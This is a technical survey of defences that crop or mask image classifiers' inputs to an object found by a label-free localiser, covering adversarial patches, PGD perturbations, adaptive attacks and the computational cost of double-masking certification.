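# Locating the object without labels to focus an adversarial defence, and attacks on the localiser

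## Attacks on image classifiers and the idea of defending only the object's region

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to map pixels to labels from large collections of examples. Much of the research on attacking them uses ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the network mislabels it, even though a person would still name the object correctly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first effective methods for attacking neural networks this way to 2013, and still describes defence against them as a challenge that needs more research.

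Some defences rely on the fact that the object usually fills only part of the image. A component called the localiser first finds the object, and the system then discards everything else or concentrates its effort on the object's region. Localisers trained without human labels have recently become good enough to be considered for this. Whether this approach helps depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to change and how much the attacker knows.

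### What the attacker may change

Most of the research uses one of two threat models, which define what the attacker can do. Under the small-perturbation model, the attacker may change every pixel, but each by no more than a fixed amount, epsilon. With epsilon at 4 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of value 100 can end anywhere from 96 to 104. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) defines the attack as finding the altered image x′ that maximises the network's score for a label of the attacker's choice, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image. A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's error, moves all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have gone beyond epsilon, and repeats. Each change has very little effect alone,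 but the effects add up across the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image.

The other threat model is the adversarial patch, where the attacker can set the pixels in a small area of the image to any value. The attacked image is x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ, where x is the original image, the mask m is 1 inside the area and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and δ is the attacker's pattern. An attacker can print a patch and put it in front of a camera. Small perturbations hardly work this way because changes in angle and lighting remove most of their effect.

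A patch can mislead a classifier without touching the object. Naseer and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network, by placing patches along the borders of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, where they were least likely to cover anything important. Accuracy fell from 75.61% to 11.00% with a patch on about 2% of the image, and to 0.78% with one on about 4%. Patches also mislead newer models. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) proposes a defence against them for vision transformers, and in *DRIFT* (2026) a patch makes a robot's control model close the gripper almost at once, before the arm has approached the object.

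The border patches are the strongest argument for looking only at the object, since a classifier that never receives the border cannot be affected by anything in it. Small perturbations provide some similar evidence. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019), a PGD attack restricted to pixels outside a detector's box still produced wrong labels. However, the test used a limited number of images, and the boxes were imprecise enough that the attack could also change a few of the object's own pixels.

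If a 224 by 224 pixel image contains an object in a 123 by 123 box, the region fraction r (the area of the box divided by the area of the image) is 15,129 / 50,176, or about 0.30. A patch covering 2% of this image measures about 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping to the box removes the patch if it is in the background. If the patch is inside the box, cropping makes matters worse in one respect, because the patch then covers nearly 7% of the classifier's input.

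### What the attacker knows

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. For a defended classifier, that knowledge must include the defence and its parameters. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption and that attackers with less knowledge are the more practical case, but white-box attacks are studied to test a system against the worst case. Real attackers can use cruder methods. NIST reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and that the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation.

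White-box attacks are a realistic threat, at least for the localiser. *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues, 2023) lists 21 methods for finding objects without labels, 15 of which have public code. A defender who uses one of those 15 should expect the attacker to have the same code.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it more exactly as an attack designed after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may design a new attack. The paper also recommends running many attacks on each image and scoring the defence by the one that does the most damage to that image.

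In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy was enough for all thirteen, so they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. In 2025, NIST was still warning about defences that do well against weak attackers but fail against stronger ones. For a defence that crops to the object, an attack computed on the bare classifier and then passed through the crop is not adaptive, because it does not take the localiser into account.

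### Tokens, self-attention and learning without labels

Most recent label-free localisers use a vision transformer, a neural network that cuts the image into square tiles, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers called its feature vector. A tile and its vector together are called a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, and the network adds a class token, which belongs to no tile and gathers information about the whole image.

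The tokens then exchange information through self-attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. Siméoni and colleagues give the operation as Y = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens and d is the length of a vector. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. The softmax turns each row into weights that add up to one, and each token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by its row. For the 224-pixel image, the weights form a 197 by 197 table, and a transformer computes several such tables in every layer. After a few layers, the vector of a token on the object depends on pixels anywhere in the picture, including the background.

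In this literature, an "unsupervised" localiser is one trained without boxes or class labels. Its network learns from tasks that the training procedure generates from the images themselves, although the classifier that follows it is trained on labels. Segment Anything, a model for outlining objects, does not meet this definition because it was trained on 11 million images with a billion masks. Class activation maps do not meet it either, because they infer an object's position from a classifier trained on class labels.

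Somewhat surprisingly, transformers trained without labels can be used to locate objects. Siméoni and colleagues report that the class token's attention in these models falls mostly on foreground objects, and that transformers trained with labels to classify images do not show this tendency as strongly. The raw attention maps are too noisy to give a reliable bounding box, so methods such as LOST and TokenCut use the similarity between the tokens' key vectors instead.

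### From the image to the label

The localiser g takes an image x and returns a box. The defence D processes the crop, which is the part of the image inside the box, and the classifier f labels the result. The output is f(D(crop(x, g(x)))). D can leave the crop unchanged, so that cropping is the only defence, or it can be an elaborate procedure such as double-masking, which classifies many masked copies of an image and compares the resulting labels.

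If the box stays fixed, changes to the background cannot affect the label, because those pixels never reach f. With the 123-pixel box in the example, 35,047 of the 50,176 pixels are excluded. But the localiser g takes the entire image as input, so an attacker can either alter pixels inside the box or alter pixels anywhere in the image to make g return a different box.

The idea goes back at least to 2015, when Luo, Boix and colleagues, in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, applied convolutional networks to one region of the image and discarded the rest. The analogy was with the fovea, the small part of the retina that gives sharp vision. They used hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They also computed perturbations that accounted for the cropping and reported that the defence held up, arguing that the defender can always switch to a different crop. By the 2018 definition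 this is a weak test, because an adaptive attacker would also know about the switching.

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) raised two objections to the scheme. First, a new image comes without a hand-drawn box, so the paper used a variant of class activation maps instead. Second, blanking out the whole background makes it harder to recognise classes that the network identifies partly by their surroundings, so the paper resampled background pixels at random and kept some of them.

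More recent papers raise other doubts. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which addresses misleading backgrounds that involve no attacker, considers classifying the foreground alone. It rejects this because the foreground would have to be extracted robustly in training and in use, and extraction adds computation to every prediction. Instead, it trains the classifier on images with swapped backgrounds. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that an image with no background can still be easy to attack, citing MNIST's handwritten digits, which are white on plain black.

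Anyone building such a defence therefore needs to know how much the restriction improves robustness and reduces computing time, and how a system can find the box without labels. They also need to know whether an attacker can move the box, which is probably the hardest question to answer.

### Finding the object is not finding the patch

A larger and better-known group of defences locates the patch instead of the object, then masks or repaints it and passes on the rest of the image. The two approaches are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary and even components.

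*Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) is a clear example of a patch-finding defence. It marks the activations in an early layer of the classifier that exceed a threshold, and repeats this for 20 thresholds. For each threshold, it records how many activations are marked and how tightly they cluster. A small network takes the resulting curves as input and predicts whether the image contains a patch. If it predicts a patch, the system goes through the thresholds from highest to lowest, fills in the marked areas from their surroundings, and stops when the classifier's predicted label changes. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a single square patch, the system restored the original label for 88.69% of the images whose label the patch had changed, and changed the label for 0.71% of the clean versions of those images. With triangular patches, the figures were 50.65% and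 6.12%.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues report these numbers at the best detection threshold for each attack scenario, which a deployed system could not choose in advance. They ran their adaptive white-box attack only on object detection with single patches, so the ImageNet figures cover only attacks that were not designed to defeat Saliuitl. Defences of this kind have a poor record in this respect, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several of them.

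*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents APEX, a defence for object detectors that is closer to a borderline case because it first draws boxes around objects. It accepts every box to which the detector gives a confidence of at least 0.1, on the reasoning that a patch may push a person's score below the usual cut-off of about 0.5 but seldom below 0.1. APEX uses the boxes only to narrow its search for the patch. Inside them, it looks for unusual texture and abrupt edges, outlines the suspicious area and paints over it. This takes between 6.94 and 9.21 seconds per image on one A6000 graphics card. Wang and colleagues found that three adaptive attacks made APEX only slightly less effective. Its detector was trained on labelled boxes, so APEX is not a label-free localiser.

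The confusion matters most when a defence uses a saliency map, an image showing which pixels most influence the network's decision. The map tends to highlight the object in a clean picture but may highlight the patch in an attacked one. Naseer and colleagues tested an earlier defence that finds the most salient area and treats it as the patch. With this defence, Inception v3 labelled 67.70% of images correctly when 2% patches were present. On clean images it labelled 52.77% correctly, against 75.61% without the defence, because the defence damaged the objects. A defence that instead assumes the most salient area is the object and crops to it could end up showing the classifier mainly the patch.

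Attackers can aim for this effect. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes two attacks on vision transformers, Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool, which shape a patch so that the other tokens attend to it. It also presents its own attack, which disturbs a detection transformer's attention with a small perturbation instead of a patch. *DRIFT* measures how much attention a patch can draw when a robot's instruction mentions a bowl. The patch covered 3.5% of the image tokens, but in the first steps of a failed attempt those tokens received 28 to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the image.

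A defender also cannot assume that the brightest spot on the map marks the patch, even when the image contains one. *IAP* (2025) makes patches that are hard to see, and for the transformer Swin-Base the peak of the map lay outside the patch in 81.30% of the attacked images, the highest share among the models it tested. Often the map highlights both the object and the patch. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a map meant to expose the patch also lit up on the real robot arm. The defence therefore used the robot's joint readings to work out where the arm should be and excluded that area. A classifier of ordinary photographs has no such second source of information about where the object is, and a localiser trained without labels has no list of what counts as an object, so it may well treat a conspicuous patch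 as another candidate.

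## What discarding the background does for robustness

Suppose for now that the localiser returns the right box and that no attack can move it. The crop then removes any patch wholly outside the box and leaves a patch on the object intact. If a patch straddles the edge of the box, only the part inside the box remains.

A box also includes some background. In the earlier example of a 123 by 123 box, a round object that touches all four sides fills about 79% of the box, which leaves room in each corner for an 18 by 18 patch that does not touch the object. Removing such a patch requires a mask that follows the object's outline.

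A small perturbation covers the whole image, so the crop removes only some of it. To a linear approximation, the score for the correct label changes near the original image by w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i and wᵢ is the influence of that value on the score. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can lower the score by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|, by choosing δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ). After a crop, only the values inside the box count towards this sum, ignoring the effect of resizing the crop. The attacker in the example therefore keeps about 30% of the original effect if the influence is spread evenly over the image, and nearly all of it if the influence is concentrated on the object.

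### The foveation experiments of 2015

Luo and colleagues, who introduced cropping as a defence in 2015, tried to find out which of these is closer to the truth. They attacked three convolutional networks of the time, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring ones, which gives higher accuracy than counting only the top label.

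Two algorithms, BFGS and Sign, searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the right label out of the top five. BFGS minimises the total change to the image, and its perturbations are concentrated on the object. Sign changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that harms classification.

Luo and colleagues took perturbations computed for the whole image and kept only the part inside the hand-drawn box, or only the part outside it. The inside part lowered accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation. With the outside part alone, accuracy stayed about 40 percentage points higher. The leading explanation of adversarial examples at the time did not predict this difference. It held that a network acts as one large linear classifier of the whole image, so a perturbation could sit anywhere as long as it outweighed the score of the original picture.

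They also tested linearity directly. In a linear network, the score of the perturbation by itself, f(δ), would equal the change it causes when added to the image, f(x + δ) − f(x). They found the two to be unrelated. However, the score of the image with the perturbation added was close to the midpoint between the score of the clean image and the score with twice the perturbation. This led to their first hypothesis, local linearity, which is that a network responds linearly to small changes in regions where it recognises an object, and may respond non-linearly elsewhere. They suggested that this happens because networks behave more linearly where the image activates their rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and otherwise output zero.

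The defence follows from a second hypothesis. Cropping and resizing, written T, is itself a linear operation, so for a small perturbation on a recognised object the score after the crop splits into two terms:

f(T(x + δ)) ≈ w·T(x) + w·T(δ)

The first term comes from the object and the second from the perturbation. Networks train on objects of many sizes and positions, so the first term should hardly change when the crop moves and enlarges the object. The attacker fitted the perturbation to exact pixel positions, and training does not preserve its effect when it moves, so the second term should shrink. Luo and colleagues measured both terms before and after the crop and found that the second changed more.

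The table gives their top-5 accuracy in percent. The saliency crops are three regions chosen by a model that predicts the most conspicuous parts of a picture. The classifier's answers for the three regions are averaged.

| Network and attack | Clean image | Attacked image | Attacked, cropped to the hand-drawn box | Attacked, saliency crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, BFGS | 78.41 | 0.48 | 78.04 | 70.76 |
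| GoogLeNet, BFGS | 87.36 | 1.04 | 83.13 | 78.75 |
| VGG, BFGS | 85.36 | 0.55 | 82.58 | 81.62 |
| AlexNet, Sign | 78.41 | 0.00 | 72.10 | 66.56 |
| GoogLeNet, Sign | 87.36 | 0.06 | 72.85 | 69.95 |
| VGG, Sign | 85.36 | 0.07 | 68.56 | 73.04 |

These recoveries are impressive, but the attack was weak. The smallest perturbation that works leaves the image just past the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can undo it. After the crop to the box, a Sign perturbation had to be 5.0 to 6.3 times its original size to work again, and an attacker may well be able to use one that large. When every image received a Sign perturbation of the same size, 5.3 per pixel, the crop raised AlexNet's accuracy from 8.55% to 52.25% and VGG's from 12.38% to 48.67%.

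Cropping to the object seems to work against small perturbations mainly by moving them out of alignment with the network, rather than by discarding the background. In a second set-up, Luo and colleagues computed the perturbation on an image they had already cropped to the object, so that all of it lay inside the box. They then shifted the crop slightly, which cut off part of the object and let in a strip of background amounting to 12% of the new crop. Under BFGS, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 1.75% to 76.83%, although most of the perturbation was still there. Results from large standard crops, which each drop only about 21% of the image, also support this explanation. Against the fixed-size Sign perturbation, averaging ten of them brought AlexNet to 45.15% and GoogLeNet to 56.66%, compared with 52.25% and 61.33% for the crop to the box. For VGG, however, the box did much better, with 48.67%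 against 33.19%.

An attacker who knows the crop can restore the alignment by computing the perturbation through it, as in the second set-up. On clean crops, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG reached 81.92%, 89.39% and 91.22%. BFGS perturbations computed on those crops reduced these figures to 1.75%, 2.84% and 3.08%, and Sign perturbations reduced all three to below 1%. A fixed crop that the attacker knows therefore gives almost no protection against perturbations of the object itself.

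When Luo and colleagues switched to a single random shift after the attack, accuracy recovered to between 76.83% and 83.29% under BFGS, and to between 63.97% and 73.30% under Sign. But they chose from only ten shifts, and an attacker who expected the switch could have optimised one perturbation against all ten.

The saliency results have a similar gap. The saliency model was built on the same three networks that were under attack, yet Luo and colleagues noticed that its maps survived the perturbations. They explained that the attack aimed to change the label and did not target the saliency map. The last column of the table therefore applies only to attackers who do not target the localiser.

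### Attacks that leave the object untouched

The 40-point gap doesn't establish that the background is fairly harmless, because Luo and colleagues only cut pieces out of perturbations computed for the whole image. Later researchers optimised perturbations for the background alone.

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) placed a 42 by 42 patch near a corner of 299 by 299 images, covering about 2% of the pixels. They optimised the patch to raise the score of a target label and lower the score of the current label. Across roughly 100 combinations of image, target label and position, Inception v3 gave the target label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases, and gave some label other than the original in 98%. The patch could hold values outside the range of a real image. Moving it by a single pixel restored the original label.

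Karmon and colleagues also trained a second, more practical kind of patch on random images and random positions at once, keeping its pixel values within the valid range. They made 14 of these patches and put each in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The network predicted the patch's chosen label in 74.1% of cases and no longer predicted the original label in 78.9%. Success varied greatly between images. On photographs of an academic gown, the patch for "baseball" worked 18% of the time and the other 13 almost never worked. Random shifts are a doubtful defence against this method because the attacker can include the randomness when optimising the patch.

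Karmon and colleagues then computed which pixels would have to change to restore the original label. The patch was often not the most important area, and in some images it hardly mattered. This is a problem for a defence that searches for the patch, but cropping to the object does not require finding it. A correct crop would remove these corner patches completely, although Karmon and colleagues did not test this.

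*Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* tested small, background-only perturbations against Inception v3 on nine images, too few to give a success rate. The network's mean confidence in the correct label fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct label dropped out of the top ten for all nine, though the network had already labelled one of them, a picture of a kite, "umbrella" before the attack. The attack changed 49.1% of the pixels on average, but only 15.5% in a picture of a hammer, where confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.0004.

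The same paper tested a different remedy, training a network on images with perturbed backgrounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it treated everything except the middle of the image as background. The training cut the network's loss (a measure of its error) from 2.96 to 0.23 under a background attack, but only from 54.00 to 45.37 under an attack on the whole image. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the same training cut the loss under the whole-image attack from 68.19 to 0.55. For the photographs, then, protecting against background changes left the whole-image attack nearly as strong as before, and cropping out the background has the same limitation.

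The share of an attack's strength that comes from the background seems to vary widely. In *Top-GAP*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) used outlines of the birds in photographs of 200 species to attack either the bird or the background, changing each pixel there by one brightness level. On standard networks, attacking the bird succeeded more often than attacking the background, but only by 1.6 percentage points for EfficientNet-B0, 2.2 for ResNet-18 and 7.8 for ConvNeXt-tiny. These gaps are much smaller than Luo and colleagues' 40 points. The networks, pictures and attacks differ, so the results do not conflict, but a designer should not rely on the 40-point figure for a current classifier. Nieradzik and colleagues also changed the networks to base each prediction on a limited number of image locations, which widened the gaps to 6.4, 6.5 and 13.2 points without any localiser.

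An attacker who can repaint the entire background can do more damage. *Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) optimised a single background pattern for use behind any object, left the objects themselves unchanged, and tested the attack on 19 object detectors. For the detector YOLOv5x, mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how often it is right, fell from 0.689 to 0.261. Replacing the background with random noise lowered it to 0.593, so losing the normal surroundings accounted for less than a quarter of the drop. However, the pattern made for YOLOv5x transferred poorly. It reduced YOLOv3's score to 0.547, only slightly below the 0.574 with noise.

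Cropping could remove Lian and colleagues' pattern from a classifier's input, but only if something had already found the object. In their experiment, the component that draws the boxes failed, and a label-free localiser could fail in the same way.

### Masking everything but the object

Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, tested removing the background without moving or enlarging the object. Turning every pixel fully black or fully white makes classifiers of MNIST digits very robust, but similar treatment does little for photographs. The researchers suspected that the benefit on MNIST came from resetting the background to plain black, so they blacked out the background of more complex images in both training and testing.

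Vaishnavi and colleagues used two datasets. The first contained 100,000 training and 51,271 test images in ten classes, cut from the MS-COCO collection and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Its masks came from MS-COCO's own annotations, and the objects filled about 56% of the pixels. The second was a German collection of road signs in 43 classes, which had no such outlines. To make masks for it, they wrote a program that assumes the sign is near the centre and differs in colour from its surroundings. These masks kept only about 25% of the pixels, which the researchers attributed to the program's errors.

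The classifier was VGG-19 and the attack was PGD with 10 steps and an epsilon of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. With ordinary training on MS-COCO, masking raised accuracy under attack from 2.28% to 3.01%, which is practically nothing. On road signs it rose from 18.69% to 38.38%. They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Here masking raised accuracy under attack from 30.80% to 53.62% on MS-COCO and from 55.25% to 64.57% on road signs. Clean accuracy improved too, from 61.51% to 72.92% and from 89.54% to 91.20%. (The paper's conclusion gives the gains under attack as 21.8 and 1.7 points, which does not match its own results table.)

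With ordinary training on MS-COCO, removing the background denied the attacker 44% of the pixels, but the attack still succeeded on almost every image. This is the most informative result for a defence that relies on removal alone. Masking became useful once the network itself had some resistance to attack, which suggests combining it with another defence.

Vaishnavi and colleagues offer a partial explanation from earlier theory, in which robustness to attacks like PGD scales as 1/√d for an input of d values. Keeping 56% of the pixels should then let a classifier tolerate perturbations about 1.3 times as large, and keeping 25% should let it tolerate perturbations twice as large. This fits the larger gain on road signs with ordinary training. With adversarial training, though, MS-COCO gained more, so the number of pixels cannot fully explain the gains.

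All these gains depend on the masks being correct. The attacker could change only foreground pixels and could not alter the mask, so Vaishnavi and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound.

### Tests on later systems

Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, tested FALcon, a system that finds its own box. It starts from a grid of points and expands a window around each one until the window seems to hold a whole object. It then passes the crop it is most confident in to a ResNet-50 classifier. On clean ImageNet images, FALcon reached 72.97% accuracy, compared with 76.15% for a ResNet-50 that received the whole image.

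Mukherjee and colleagues computed perturbations on ordinary classifiers and gave the attacked images to FALcon. With PGD on a ResNet-34 and an epsilon of 8, FALcon labelled 49.83% of the images correctly and the plain ResNet-50 labelled 31.46% correctly. With PGD on a ResNet-50, the plain network's accuracy fell to zero and FALcon's was 37.54%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 without cropping scored 47.68% in the same test, but only 47.91% on clean images.

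A second system, GFNet, did better than FALcon, with 57.82% and 51.85%. But GFNet processes the whole image in low resolution before choosing regions, and Mukherjee and colleagues attribute part of its robustness to the low resolution, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the background.

The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the crop. The tests therefore repeat Luo and colleagues' first set-up on better networks, but not their second, in which a perturbation computed through the crop removed nearly all the protection. FALcon's 37.54% may be due as much to misalignment as to the missing background.

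Work from 2026 has looked more at misleading backgrounds that occur without an attacker. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) tested a mask that suppresses the background on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, such as a dragonfly on a textured chair. It also tested images in which the object was placed on a randomly chosen background. In one example, the unmasked baseline labelled a jay as a sea lion and the masked model got it right, but the paper selected its examples to show such successes. ImageNet-A's pictures are sometimes called "natural adversarial examples", but nobody optimised their pixels against the classifier, so good results on them are only weak evidence that the mask would protect against an attacker who does.

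### Lost context and clipped objects

Cropping also changes the classifier's predictions on unattacked images. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, cropping these images to the hand-drawn box raised top-5 accuracy from 78.41% to 81.92% for AlexNet, from 87.36% to 89.39% for GoogLeNet and from 85.36% to 91.22% for VGG.

Averages like these can hide large differences between classes. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one behind the 2015 experiments) used Segment Anything to remove the background from 50 images in each ImageNet class. A significant portion of the classes lost accuracy, while others lost little or gained. The group concludes that even robust models depend on context for some classes. A rectangular crop probably reduces accuracy less, because it keeps some of the surroundings that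 masks following the object's outline remove.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues therefore argue against suppressing the background in every image, which their earlier method did. Their new method estimates how much the background helps. During training, a second classifier processes each image with and without the object, and a small network learns to predict from the image whether the background supports the right label or misleads. The main classifier's training then discounts only the misleading part. This lets the background count to varying degrees, whereas a crop either keeps or discards each pixel.

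*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* trains the classifier on images with swapped backgrounds. This method needs the object's outline only during training, so an attacker has no box to move when the classifier is in use. But the classifier still receives the background, including any patch in the corner.

The other drawback is that the box can cut off part of the object. Luo and colleagues' shifted crops suggest that a small error does little harm. On clean images, one random shift changed top-5 accuracy from 81.92% to 81.23% for AlexNet, from 89.39% to 89.10% for GoogLeNet and from 91.22% to 91.32% for VGG. Their saliency crops, which could also cut into the object, reached 80.73%, 89.22% and 89.57% on the same three networks, though averaging three crops may have made up for a bad one.

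An automatic localiser can miss by more than that. If the 123 by 123 box in the example is 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low, it keeps only about 70% of an object that fills the true box. A margin of 20 pixels on every side would include the whole object again, but the box would then cover 53% of the image instead of 30%, and patches in the added area would reach the classifier.

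## How much computation the restriction saves

Cropping gives the defence fewer pixels to process, but the localiser also takes time. Whether the whole system gets faster depends mostly on how often the defence runs the classifier.

Take one pass of the classifier over a full-size image as the unit of cost. A defence that makes N passes over the full image costs N. A system that first runs a localiser of cost L, and then makes n passes inside the box at a cost of ρ each, costs L + nρ. Cropping saves computation when

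L + nρ < N

An adversarially trained classifier needs only one pass, so N and n are both 1 and the condition becomes L < 1 − ρ. If the system enlarges the crop back to the classifier's normal 224 by 224 input size, the network does as much arithmetic on the crop as on the whole photograph, so ρ is 1 and no localiser can meet the condition. A localiser that runs a transformer of the classifier's size uses about as much computation as one classifier pass, so adding it roughly doubles the total.

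A vision transformer can also process the crop at its original size by dropping the tokens outside the box before the first layer. The 123 by 123 box in the running example touches 64 to 81 of the image's 196 tiles, depending on how it lines up with the grid. Most of the computation in a transformer of this size grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so ρ falls to roughly 0.33 to 0.41. Even then, a single-pass defence with a one-pass localiser takes about 1.3 to 1.4 passes instead of 1.

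A system could run a single network, find the object from its tokens and drop the other tokens halfway through. Locating the object would then add almost no computation, but the object's tokens would already carry information from the background, so the system would lose much of the protection that cropping provides.

The saving is different for defences that run a network many times on each image, such as double-masking and diffusion purification, which repaints the image in many small steps. The amount of computation is easier to work out for double-masking because it depends directly on the size of the region.

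### Double-masking step by step

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced double-masking, a defence against adversarial patches that works with any image classifier. The defender does not know where the patch is, but assumes an upper limit on its size. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker has no influence on what remains, and classifiers can usually still recognise a partly hidden object. The difficulty is telling which masked copy of the image has the patch fully covered.

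The first step is to build a covering mask set, a set of masks chosen so that any patch of the assumed size, wherever it lies, is completely covered by at least one of them. Masks the same size as the patch would have to be placed at every possible position, which means about 40,000 masks for a 24 by 24 patch on a 224 by 224 image. Larger masks can be spaced further apart, so fewer are needed. For example, covering every position of a two-pixel patch in a one-dimensional image of six pixels takes five masks that are two pixels wide, but only three that are three pixels wide.

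In general, masks of width m placed s pixels apart cover any patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. A patch of that width can stick out of one mask only if it starts at or beyond the point where the next mask begins. For an image of width w, a patch of width p and a budget of k masks per side, Xiang and colleagues therefore set

s = ⌈(w − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image with k = 6, the stride s is 33 and the mask width m is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each side, which gives 36 masks in total.

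To label an image, the system then proceeds as follows:

1. It classifies one copy of the image for each mask. If all the copies get the same label, it outputs that label and stops.
2. If they do not, it notes the most common label and goes through the masks that produced a different one. It keeps each of these masks in place, adds every mask in the set as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all of these two-mask copies get the same label as the one-mask copy, the system outputs that label.
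3. If no disagreeing mask passes this test, the system outputs the most common label from the first round.

The certificate holds if the classifier gives the clean image the right label under every pair of masks, which a tester can check. No patch of the assumed size can then change the output. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask covers it completely. The copy with that mask is identical to a masked copy of the clean image, so it gets the right label, with or without a second mask. A disagreeing mask with a wrong label fails the second round, because one of its second masks also covers the patch and restores the right label. If the right label was the most common one in the first round, every disagreeing mask therefore fails and the system outputs the right label in step 3. Otherwise, the mask that covers the patch is among the disagreeing masks, and it passes the second round.

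The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's method, so it also holds against a white-box attacker who designs an adaptive attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet the condition. Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer on ImageNet and certified 60.4% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Accuracy on clean images was 83.8%, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence.

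Certification takes far more passes than ordinary use. The order of the two masks makes no difference, and a mask can be paired with itself, so k² masks give k²(k² + 1)/2 combinations. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, calculate this as 666 for 36 masks. Certification requires the true label, so the tester runs it once per test image and cannot run it on new images. But 666 is also the most passes that labelling an image in use can take, if the system stores each result to avoid classifying the same masked copy twice.

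### Counting masks on a crop

The figures in this example are calculated from PatchCleanser's formulas, and nobody has measured them on a real system. They assume the box is correct and stays fixed. They don't show whether the certificate still holds when an attacker can move the box.

Applying the same 64-pixel masks, with the same stride of 33, only inside the 123-pixel box requires three starting positions per side (0, 33 and 59). This reduces the number of masks from 36 to 9 and the number of certification pairs from 666 to 45. With a localiser that takes one pass, the first round takes 10 passes instead of 36. The first round would still save computation with any localiser that needs fewer than 27 passes, which leaves room for quite an elaborate one.

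The saving is larger when the second round runs. In the worst case, the full image needs 666 passes, while the crop needs 45 plus one for the localiser. If the transformer drops the tokens outside the box instead of enlarging the crop, the 10 passes of the first round take only as much computation as 4 or 5 full passes, although the classifier then has to work well with fewer tokens than usual.

The number of masks goes up in steps as the box grows:

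| Side of the box (pixels) | Region fraction r | Masks | Certification pairs | First round, with a one-pass localiser | Share of the box under one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.19 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 44% |
| 123 | 0.30 | 9 | 45 | 10 | 27% |
| 163 | 0.53 | 16 | 136 | 17 | 15% |
| 196 | 0.77 | 25 | 325 | 26 | 11% |
| 224 (whole image) | 1.00 | 36 | 666 | 37 | 8% |

The 163-pixel box is the example box with its 20-pixel safety margin. The margin raises the first round from 10 passes to 17. A box wider than 196 pixels needs all 36 masks, so the localiser only adds computation.

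The main drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that each mask hides 27% of the crop, because cropping enlarges the masks relative to the input, just as it does the patch. Two masks together can hide 54%, and a certificate requires the classifier to give the right label even then. All nine masks also overlap in a square of 5 by 5 pixels at the centre of the box, so the classifier never receives the exact centre of the object in any masked copy.

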